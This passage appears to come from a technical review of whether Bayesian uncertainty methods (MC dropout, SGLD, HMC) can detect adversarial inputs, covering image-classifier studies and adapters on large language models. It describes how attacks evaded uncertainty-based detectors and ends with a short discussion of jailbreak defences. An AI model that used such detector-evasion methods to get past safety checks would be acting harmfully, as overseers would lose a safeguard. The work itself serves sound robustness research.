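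Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack to fool the classifier and the detector together. Their first attempt failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. The variance depends on softmax probabilities, which can differ by several orders of magnitude, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. This failure could have been mistaken for robustness. They later got past the detector by attacking the average over several dropout networks, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

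They eventually defeated all ten detectors, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked the same as the originals. But dropout made the attacker's job harder. Another review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), lists among their conclusions that randomness can increase the change an attack needs. Smith and Gal described the dropout detector as a partial exception to the general failure.

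Malinin and Gales (2018) reported weaker results for dropout in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They counted an attack as successful only if it both changed the prediction and escaped detection. They set the detector's threshold so that this success rate equalled the share of normal images wrongly rejected. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information from MC dropout performed almost exactly as well as the entropy of one ordinary network. Both detected one-step attacks, but ten-step attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, even with small changes to the image.

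Those attacks did not target the detector either, so this result seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's 95% detection rate on the same dataset. The results may differ because the attacks stop at different points. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error, which leaves the image near a class boundary, where dropout masks disagree. A ten-step attack can move the image further past the boundary, as in Feinman and colleagues' longer test.

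Malinin and Gales trained their own method, the prior network, to be uncertain on chosen unfamiliar images. When they also trained it on one-step attacks, ten-step attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time. It also resisted an attack aimed at its uncertainty better than dropout did, but Malinin and Gales wrote that stronger tests were needed. Feng and colleagues report that Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues later broke OOD detection in models that, like prior networks, output a Dirichlet distribution.

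### Why mutual information should work

Smith and Gal asked which measure of uncertainty a detector should use. Predictive entropy is high for a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, even if nobody has tampered with it, so a detector based on entropy raises false alarms on ambiguous images. Mutual information should stay low for such images and rise only where the plausible networks disagree.

They tested this by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which gives two faint, overlapping digits that look unlike any training image. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Averaging those numbers for two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked for the pixel averages and stayed roughly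 constant for the plausible digits, as expected.

Smith and Gal also showed why the variance used by Feinman and colleagues had worked. Expanding the logarithms in the formula for mutual information gives a series whose leading term is the variance summed over the classes. In the example of two passes that give 90/10 and 10/90, this sum is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.37 with natural logarithms, or 0.53 bits.

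Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so an attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough defeats both measures, even without targeting either.

This can only happen if the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer somewhere within the attacker's reach. Smith and Gal found many such places when using dropout. They trained an autoencoder to compress digits into two numbers, so they could map possible images and the uncertainty for each. The map had confident "holes" like those in their separate work on idealised networks. One contained a meaningless scribble that the dropout network classified as a 2.

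They attributed the holes to dropout staying near one peak of the posterior, and suggested combining dropout networks trained from different random starts. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes. They warned that such an ensemble approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many peaks of similar weight and training reaches each about equally often. They did not test the ensemble against attacks.

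### The cats-and-dogs test and its correction

Smith and Gal's main test used photographs of cats and dogs. They replaced the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network with dropout and a new output layer, and kept the weights in all the earlier layers fixed. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a mixture of clean and noisy ones, using 20 dropout passes. The table shows the reported AUROC, in per cent, for attacks that could change each pixel by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

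| Attack | Ordinary network, entropy | MC dropout, entropy | MC dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 43.9 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Many steps | 32.2 | 7.1 | 72.8 |
| Many steps with momentum | 34.7 | 4.8 | 65.7 |

Only mutual information did better than guessing. The entropy scores are far below 50% because the network was more confident about attacked photographs than about normal ones. A detector could therefore flag unusually low entropy, and Malinin and Gales suggested flagging values that are either too high or too low. But an attacker who knows this can stop altering the photograph when the network's confidence looks normal.

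In Smith and Gal's table, the many-step attack changed the label in 90% of cases with dropout and 76% without it. These results do not support their claim that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones.

Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three errors that made the detector look better than it was.

- Batch normalisation was still in training mode, so the network rescaled each group of images using that group's own averages. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through separately, and the detector could pick up on differences between the groups instead of signs of tampering.
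- The code cut off the noisy images' pixel values at 0 and 1, although the values were on a scale about 255 times as large. This destroyed most of the content and left the noisy images looking much alike. The network had very low mutual information on them, which made them easy to accept as harmless.
- The code applied the softmax function twice during the attack, the same mistake that had weakened attacks in the work on robust accuracy.

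After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than random, even under the original ten-step attack, which did not target the uncertainty. Mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. A stronger attack that also targeted the uncertainty cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector. Feng and colleagues used a different score from AUROC, so the exact drop from the original 73% is unknown. The argument for mutual information may still hold for an accurate posterior, but this experiment no longer supports it for dropout.

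### SGLD and dropout against a weaker attacker

Wang and colleagues compared SGLD and MC dropout in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*. The network classified digits and had one hidden layer of 100 units. The attacker knew the architecture and used one sampled network to alter 6,000 images. The defender measured the variance across 1,000 sampled networks. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

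| Network the attacker held | Attack | MC dropout | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dropout sample | FGSM | 89.5 | 94.0 |
| One dropout sample | PGD | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| One SGLD sample | FGSM | 55.0 | 83.8 |
| One SGLD sample | PGD | 56.9 | 85.0 |

SGLD did better than dropout in all four rows, and by nearly 30 points when the attacker held an SGLD sample, where dropout was only slightly better than guessing. But an attacker who has obtained a network from the defender would normally have the same type the defender uses. In that case dropout does better, scoring 88% to 90% compared with 84% to 85% for SGLD.

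Dropout's low scores are also hard to interpret because the AUROC counts every altered image as one to detect, whether or not it fools the network being tested. The dropout network may have correctly classified images designed to fool an SGLD sample, and low uncertainty would then be the right response. Checking this would require counting only the altered images that the dropout network misclassified.

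Wang and colleagues wrote that a convincing test would need a harder dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and attacks that exploit the detection method. In their results, SGLD's uncertainty responds more strongly to images altered using one sampled network, but this doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who has the whole set of samples.

### Detection under white-box attack

Feng and colleagues also tested detection in the white-box setting, where there was already a theoretical reason to expect it to fail. They cite Florian Tramèr's proof that a reliable detector could be turned into a robust classifier, although an impractically slow one. Since robust classification has been so hard to achieve, claims of reliable detection deserve as much suspicion as claims of robust classification.

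They measured detection by average selective accuracy. The system rejects the inputs with the highest predictive entropy, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%. Suppose a test set has 50 clean images, all classified correctly, and 50 attacked ones, all misclassified. If the system rejects 25 attacked images, it is right on 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%. If it rejects 25 clean images instead, it is right on only 25 of 75, or 33%.

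Feng and colleagues give the limits of the score as 87.5 for a perfect detector and 12.5 for one that rejects every clean image first, with 50 for random rejection. Those limits assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as rejections increase. Accuracy follows a curve instead (in the example it is 67%, where a straight line would give 75%), so the correct limits are about 85 and 15. A score can go above 85 if the classifier still gets some attacked images right.

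The next table compares PGD that targets only accuracy with a two-stage attack that also lowers the uncertainty. Both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change the image. All the networks are the small convolutional ones from the robust accuracy tests.

| Method | MNIST, accuracy only | MNIST, both | Clothing, accuracy only | Clothing, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
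| MC dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 35.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.8 | 17.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 |

Every method except HMC did much worse than random rejection, even when the attack ignored uncertainty. The detector mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. The limit on mutual information makes this expected, because PGD drives the averaged prediction towards certainty in a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, where HMC would have taken too much computation, the two-stage attack reduced the other three methods' scores to about 20. Testing only a one-step attack would have hidden the problem, because dropout scored 83.3 under FGSM on MNIST, close to HMC's 86.7.

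### Did the better posterior fail less?

None of the four methods worked well enough to use as a detector. HMC scored 60.2 on MNIST, less than a third of the way from random rejection to perfect detection, and 41.3 on clothing, which is worse than random. The attacks were also fairly simple, and Feng and colleagues did not tune them to do as much damage as possible.

Yet HMC beat dropout by 33 points on MNIST and by 12 on clothing under the two-stage attack. Its wrong answers were also less confident. The average negative log-likelihood over the MNIST images that the system accepted was 4.5 for HMC and 10.0 for dropout, so the correct label typically received a probability of about 1 in 90 with HMC and 1 in 23,000 with dropout. Feng and colleagues write that they expected the approximate methods to be less robust than HMC on these measures. Smith and Gal's finding that dropout's uncertainty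 has holes is consistent with this.

However, the comparison has several weaknesses. The HMC run was so short that its samples may not represent the posterior much better than dropout does. To save memory, Feng and colleagues ran HMC on only 10,000 MNIST training images, and they mention no such limit for the other methods. A posterior based on less data is wider, which could raise HMC's uncertainty on attacked images regardless of sampling quality. The appendix lists an accuracy of about 96% for this run, but the main results list 99.3% for HMC, so the reported scores may come from a different setup.

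The attack may have been weaker against HMC. If HMC's samples disagree more than dropout's, the ten samples the attack used at each step approximate the average of all 100 less reliably for HMC than for dropout. Rerunning the attack with all 100 would show how much of HMC's lead remains. The experiment also included no SG-MCMC method, so it gives only indirect support for expecting SGLD or SGHMC to beat dropout here.

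### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

An attacker can also start with an input that the system should reject. Feng and colleagues tested a digit classifier on a mix of digit and clothing images, altering only the clothing images to make the classifier less uncertain about them. They ran the reverse test on a clothing classifier and tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on altered images of house numbers. The score is again average selective accuracy, and every answer on an unfamiliar image counts as wrong.

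| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | HMC, unaltered | HMC, attacked | Dropout, unaltered | Dropout, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 83.9 | 47.2 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Clothing | Digits | 77.6 | 45.1 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | – | – | 77.5 | 15.3 |

Without an attack, HMC and dropout scored almost equally well, and both came close to the best possible score on digits. Under PGD, HMC scored slightly worse than random rejection. Dropout fell close to the minimum score and reached it on CIFAR-10, where it rejected almost all the familiar photographs before the altered house numbers. A hospital using such a detector would send ordinary scans to a radiologist and let the altered ones through.

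HMC and dropout would have scored equally well on an ordinary OOD benchmark, so a good AUROC on unaltered images is weak evidence of security. Other kinds of detector have the same problem. Feng and colleagues cite work in which Huimin Zeng and colleagues broke OOD detection in deep ensembles and RBF-kernel methods, even though an RBF kernel's uncertainty follows the training data more closely than a ReLU network's.

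### Attackers without access to the model

Uncertainty may be more useful against an attacker who cannot see the model. Malinin and Gales made attacks on one network and tried them on others of the same type, trained from different random starts. Uncertainty from dropout, and even from an ordinary network, then exposed nearly all the attacks, including those designed to evade detection. Malinin and Gales concluded that the gaps an attacker finds in one network's uncertainty are hard to exploit in another.

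Carlini and Wagner reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that they broke all ten detectors without access to the defender's trained detector. For some of the other detectors, they trained a substitute detector on separate data and altered the images more strongly so the errors would carry over. Malinin and Gales may not have made that adjustment in their attacks. Feng and colleagues left this setting for Bayesian networks to future work.

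## Can either method be used with large language models?

Researchers have applied both methods to large language models, but mostly to a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. In the most direct comparison, the best sampler was better calibrated than MC dropout, though rescaling an ordinary model's confidence gave most of the same improvement. No published study appears to have tested SG-MCMC on adversarial prompts.

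### Models trained without dropout

MC dropout is justified by dropout training, which most large language models no longer use. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that these models usually see their training text only once and so overfit very little. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word, with varying amounts of dropout. The models did better without dropout on language modelling, grammar, question answering and natural language inference. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) notes that dropout is often disabled at the scale of models such as Qwen2.5, and *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that the LLaMA models have no dropout layers.

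One can still switch off random units at test time in a language model trained without dropout, but the results are hard to interpret as samples from a posterior. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires weights that minimise the loss averaged over random dropout masks. Training without masks minimises a different loss, so the spread of the masked networks' predictions only shows how sensitive the trained network is to losing units.

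Applying dropout to a model that was not trained with it can lower its accuracy. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, dropping 1% of the outputs of some higher layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%. Adding small random numbers to the signals instead gave an accuracy of 70.8%, although the model had not trained with that noise either. The paper suggests that dropout does more harm because it removes information entirely.

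### Storage, passes and adapters

Fine-tuning offers a way around this problem. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 weights. Developers can train this adapter with dropout even if the original model had none. The dropout argument then applies to the adapter, while the pretrained weights stay fixed and contribute no uncertainty.

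Adapters also solve SG-MCMC's storage problem. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so thirty samples of it take 420 GB. Thirty samples of a 20-million-weight adapter take 1.2 GB, plus one copy of the original model.

| What varies | Method | Storage (GB) | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | SG-MCMC | 420 | 30 |
| Whole model | MC dropout | 14 | 30 |
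| Adapter | SG-MCMC | 15.2 | 30 |
| Adapter | MC dropout | 14.04 | 30 |

MC dropout stores only one copy of the model but still needs thirty passes through it. For a 500-token answer (a token is a word or part of one), averaging the predictions at every token means processing 15,000 tokens instead of 500. The exception, as with image networks, is dropout applied only before the final layer, a design that *RewardUQ* (2026) describes.

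Sampling all the weights of a language model would also take a lot of training. Welling and Teh estimated that SGLD needs roughly one pass through the data to cross the posterior once, and pretraining often makes only one pass. Researchers therefore start from a trained model and usually sample only some of its weights.

SGLD can run on large language models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used it on reward models (models that score another model's answers) built from the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. The paper used SGLD to remove biases, not to measure uncertainty. It also added a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, so the samples describe the neighbourhood of one solution.

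### Other ways to put a distribution on an adapter

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares MC dropout with its main alternatives on adapters for the Qwen3 models. It does not include SG-MCMC. The alternatives are as follows.

- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter. Its width in each direction depends on how sharply the loss curves there.
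- BLoB is a variational method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight in A.
- ScalaBL puts the distribution on only r numbers per adapter, where r is the rank. It places them between the two matrices, so the addition becomes B · diag(s) · A with a random vector s.
- An ensemble of adapters trains several from different random seeds.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) reports that ScalaBL adds only about 1,000 parameters. This matches a count of one mean and one variance for each number in s, which gives 1,024 parameters for 64 adapters of rank 8. A related method in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) puts a random mask in the same position as s and keeps it on at test time, which amounts to dropout on the adapter's ranks.

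### MC dropout and Langevin sampling side by side

*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with two samplers on the same benchmark. The first is SGLD, which the paper calls SG-LMC. The second, the paper's own RA-LMC, limits the effect of rare, extremely large gradient errors. It takes gradients from three small batches, finds a central value that one outlier cannot move far, and adds a limited correction from a fourth batch.

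They fine-tuned two models with 4 billion weights each. Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice science questions from OpenBookQA, and a version that also accepts images answered yes/no questions about medical scans from SLAKE. The methods that use sampling averaged ten predictions per question. In the table, NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better for both NLL and calibration error.

| Method | Science accuracy (%) | Science NLL | Science calibration error | Scans accuracy (%) | Scans NLL | Scans calibration error |
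|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 0.617 | 0.070 | 89.2 | 1.070 | 0.103 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 0.293 | 0.031 | 89.2 | 0.278 | 0.036 |
| MC dropout | 91.3 | 0.545 | 0.066 | 89.4 | 0.832 | 0.098 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 91.6 | 0.459 | 0.058 | 90.0 | 0.660 | 0.084 |
| Laplace | 91.9 | 0.317 | 0.093 | 89.4 | 0.283 | 0.066 |
| BLoB | 90.8 | 0.299 | 0.028 | 88.9 | 0.242 | 0.021 |
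| SG-LMC | 86.7 | 0.370 | 0.045 | 89.9 | 0.289 | 0.059 |
| RA-LMC | 92.1 | 0.264 | 0.030 | 90.6 | 0.254 | 0.051 |

MC dropout improved only slightly on ordinary fine-tuning. The two samplers, SG-LMC and RA-LMC, were much better calibrated, but SG-LMC lost almost five points of accuracy on the science questions. RA-LMC avoided that loss. It was more accurate than dropout, but only by about four questions on each test, out of 500 and 355.

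Temperature scaling, which needs no sampling, gave most of the same improvement. It had almost the same calibration error as RA-LMC on the science questions and a lower one on the scans, though RA-LMC had a better log-likelihood on both. Samplawski and colleagues also found temperature scaling competitive on the science questions, for models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They recommend it to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

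They also explain that such tests don't distinguish the methods well because a pretrained model can already answer most of the questions, which leaves little for fine-tuning to improve. On a similar set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On Winogrande, a commonsense test with more room for improvement, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small. With more training data, all the methods gave similar results.

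The RA-LMC results also don't show that the sampler came close to the posterior. Sahin and colleagues proved their convergence results for a step-size rule that is hard to apply to a large model. In the language model experiments, they instead used AdamW, a standard training algorithm that gives each weight its own step size, and added Gaussian noise after each update. Rajpal and colleagues had warned that separate step sizes change the sampled distribution without a correction. Even the proven guarantee is limited, because its error measure can be small when a sampler samples separate peaks of the posterior in the wrong proportions.

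### Small batches and small heads

Large models leave little memory for large batches, which makes batch noise a more serious problem for SGLD. Sahin and colleagues measured the gradient errors while training with only four examples per batch. The errors were occasionally extreme and grew with distance from the final weights.

*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) tests a different remedy, a sampler that moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to set the probability of each direction. A huge gradient therefore cannot cause a huge step. On a linear regression problem with a known posterior, using batches of eight and the larger of two step sizes, the KL divergence from the posterior was 19.9 for SGLD and 6.1 for the new sampler. With all 1,000 examples in each batch, it was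 0.058 for both.

They then classified film reviews using signals from a frozen language model with 350 million weights, sampling only a small two-layer network on top. SGLD's accuracy and log-likelihood got worse with small batches, while the new sampler stayed stable. Limiting the gradient part of each SGLD step also improved on plain SGLD. The study had no dropout baseline.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) directly compare cyclical SG-MCMC with MC dropout on a small network. They froze RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million weights, and trained one linear layer on top to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments. The training labels kept the disagreement among human annotators. They used 30 samples for cyclical SG-MCMC and 20 passes for MC dropout.

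| Measure | No sampling | MC dropout | Cyclical SG-MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.193 |
| AUROC for wrong answers, entropy (%) | 68.3 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| AUROC for wrong answers, mutual information (%) | – | 53.7 | 63.9 |

The sampler was worse calibrated, but its uncertainty estimates were somewhat better at identifying its mistakes. Inoshita and Ueno attribute the poor calibration to predictions that spread probability over several emotions, as the annotators did. But their temperature-scaling results suggest that the sampler was overconfident. Its best temperature was about 2, which makes predictions less confident, while the best temperature for dropout was about 0.7, which makes them more confident.

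Before temperature scaling, the sampler's predictions were closer to the distribution of annotators' labels, with a distance of 0.490 compared with 0.537 for dropout. Temperature scaling reduced dropout's distance to 0.479. The experiment was also a weak test of cyclical sampling's main strength, which is exploring several peaks in the posterior, because the posterior of a single linear layer with a Gaussian prior has only one peak.

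### Unfamiliar inputs

The main comparison by Sahin and colleagues uses only ordinary test questions, so it does not show how either method responds to unfamiliar ones. Samplawski and colleagues tested a covariate shift by adding noise to the medical scans shown to a model with 8 billion weights. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. Under the heaviest noise, adapters with ordinary fine-tuning still made confident predictions on the questions they got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL and the Laplace approximation were much less certain on theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

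The evidence for SG-MCMC on unfamiliar text is less encouraging. In *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) used SGHMC to sample the last attention layer of Llama 3 8B, about 218 million weights. A single chain gave no useful epistemic uncertainty on Samoan text, possibly because it stayed around one solution. In a toy example from the same paper, a single chain had trouble moving between peaks, but parallel chains covered them.

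### How much adapters can disagree

Sampling only an adapter may leave out most of the disagreement that separately trained language models would show. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement as the reduction in loss from pooling several models' predictions. If the models' average loss is 0.30 above the lowest possible value and the pooled prediction's loss is 0.25 above it, the disagreement is 0.05. The remaining 0.25 includes mistakes that all the models share, which no measure of disagreement can detect.

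They trained small text models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. If b is the length of the shared part and T the length of the whole run, the fraction of disagreement lost was about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Models that share half their training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and those that share 90% lose about 82%. Training only adapters from a late checkpoint reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four, compared with continuing to train all the weights. This loss of disagreement affects any method that stays near one pretrained model, including MC dropout and a short SG-MCMC chain on an adapter.

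Disagreement among separately trained models was more useful. It was higher on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. In the larger public models, it also predicted gaps in a model's knowledge better than a single model's entropy did. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated these gaps by comparing each model with a stronger reference model.

### Sampling networks or sampling answers

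A common alternative keeps the weights fixed and samples several answers from one model. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. For example, the semantic entropy is 1 bit if ten answers split evenly between two dates, and 0 if all ten give the same date in different words.

Uncertainty estimates based on differences between sampled answers fail when the model repeats the same mistake. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which all five sampled answers are wrong in the same way, so the semantic entropy is 0. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), Qwen3-8B writes three programs with the same error, and the entropy is again 0. *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that such methods capture only the uncertainty present in one set of weights.

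Sampling several networks can reveal some of these errors. Suppose one plausible network always answers 1912 and another always answers 1915. Repeated answers from either one have an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers have 1 bit, all of it mutual information. If the networks are instead asked to name a French city, both might spread their answers over the same correct options. Repeated answers from either one then have high entropy even though they are correct, but the mutual information is low.

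Neither approach checks whether an answer is true. If every sampled network learned the same falsehood from the pretraining text, they will all repeat it. Networks can also disagree harmlessly by using different words for the same idea, so it is better to compare the meanings of whole answers than individual tokens.

Sampling an answer from the Bayesian predictive distribution requires drawing a network and using it for the entire answer. With MC dropout, the same mask must be kept from the first token to the last. Thirty answers from thirty networks then take about as much computation as thirty from one, except that each network has to process the prompt separately. But one answer per network gives only the total uncertainty. Measuring mutual information requires several answers from each network, or the probability that each network assigns to the others' answers.

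### Adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. *LightDefense* (2025) defends against jailbreaks using uncertainty estimated from altered prompts and repeated sampling, not from a distribution over weights. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses SGLD, but to defend against harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The main comparisons of MC dropout on language models don't include adversarial prompts.

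The results on images give little reason to expect strong protection, since attackers who knew the model found inputs on which the sampled networks were confidently wrong. Jailbreaks add a further difficulty because uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about whether to comply, and a model can be quite certain how to continue a harmful answer. A useful test would let the attacker optimise the prompt against the averaged prediction and the uncertainty score together, and compare SG-MCMC with MC dropout on the same adapter.
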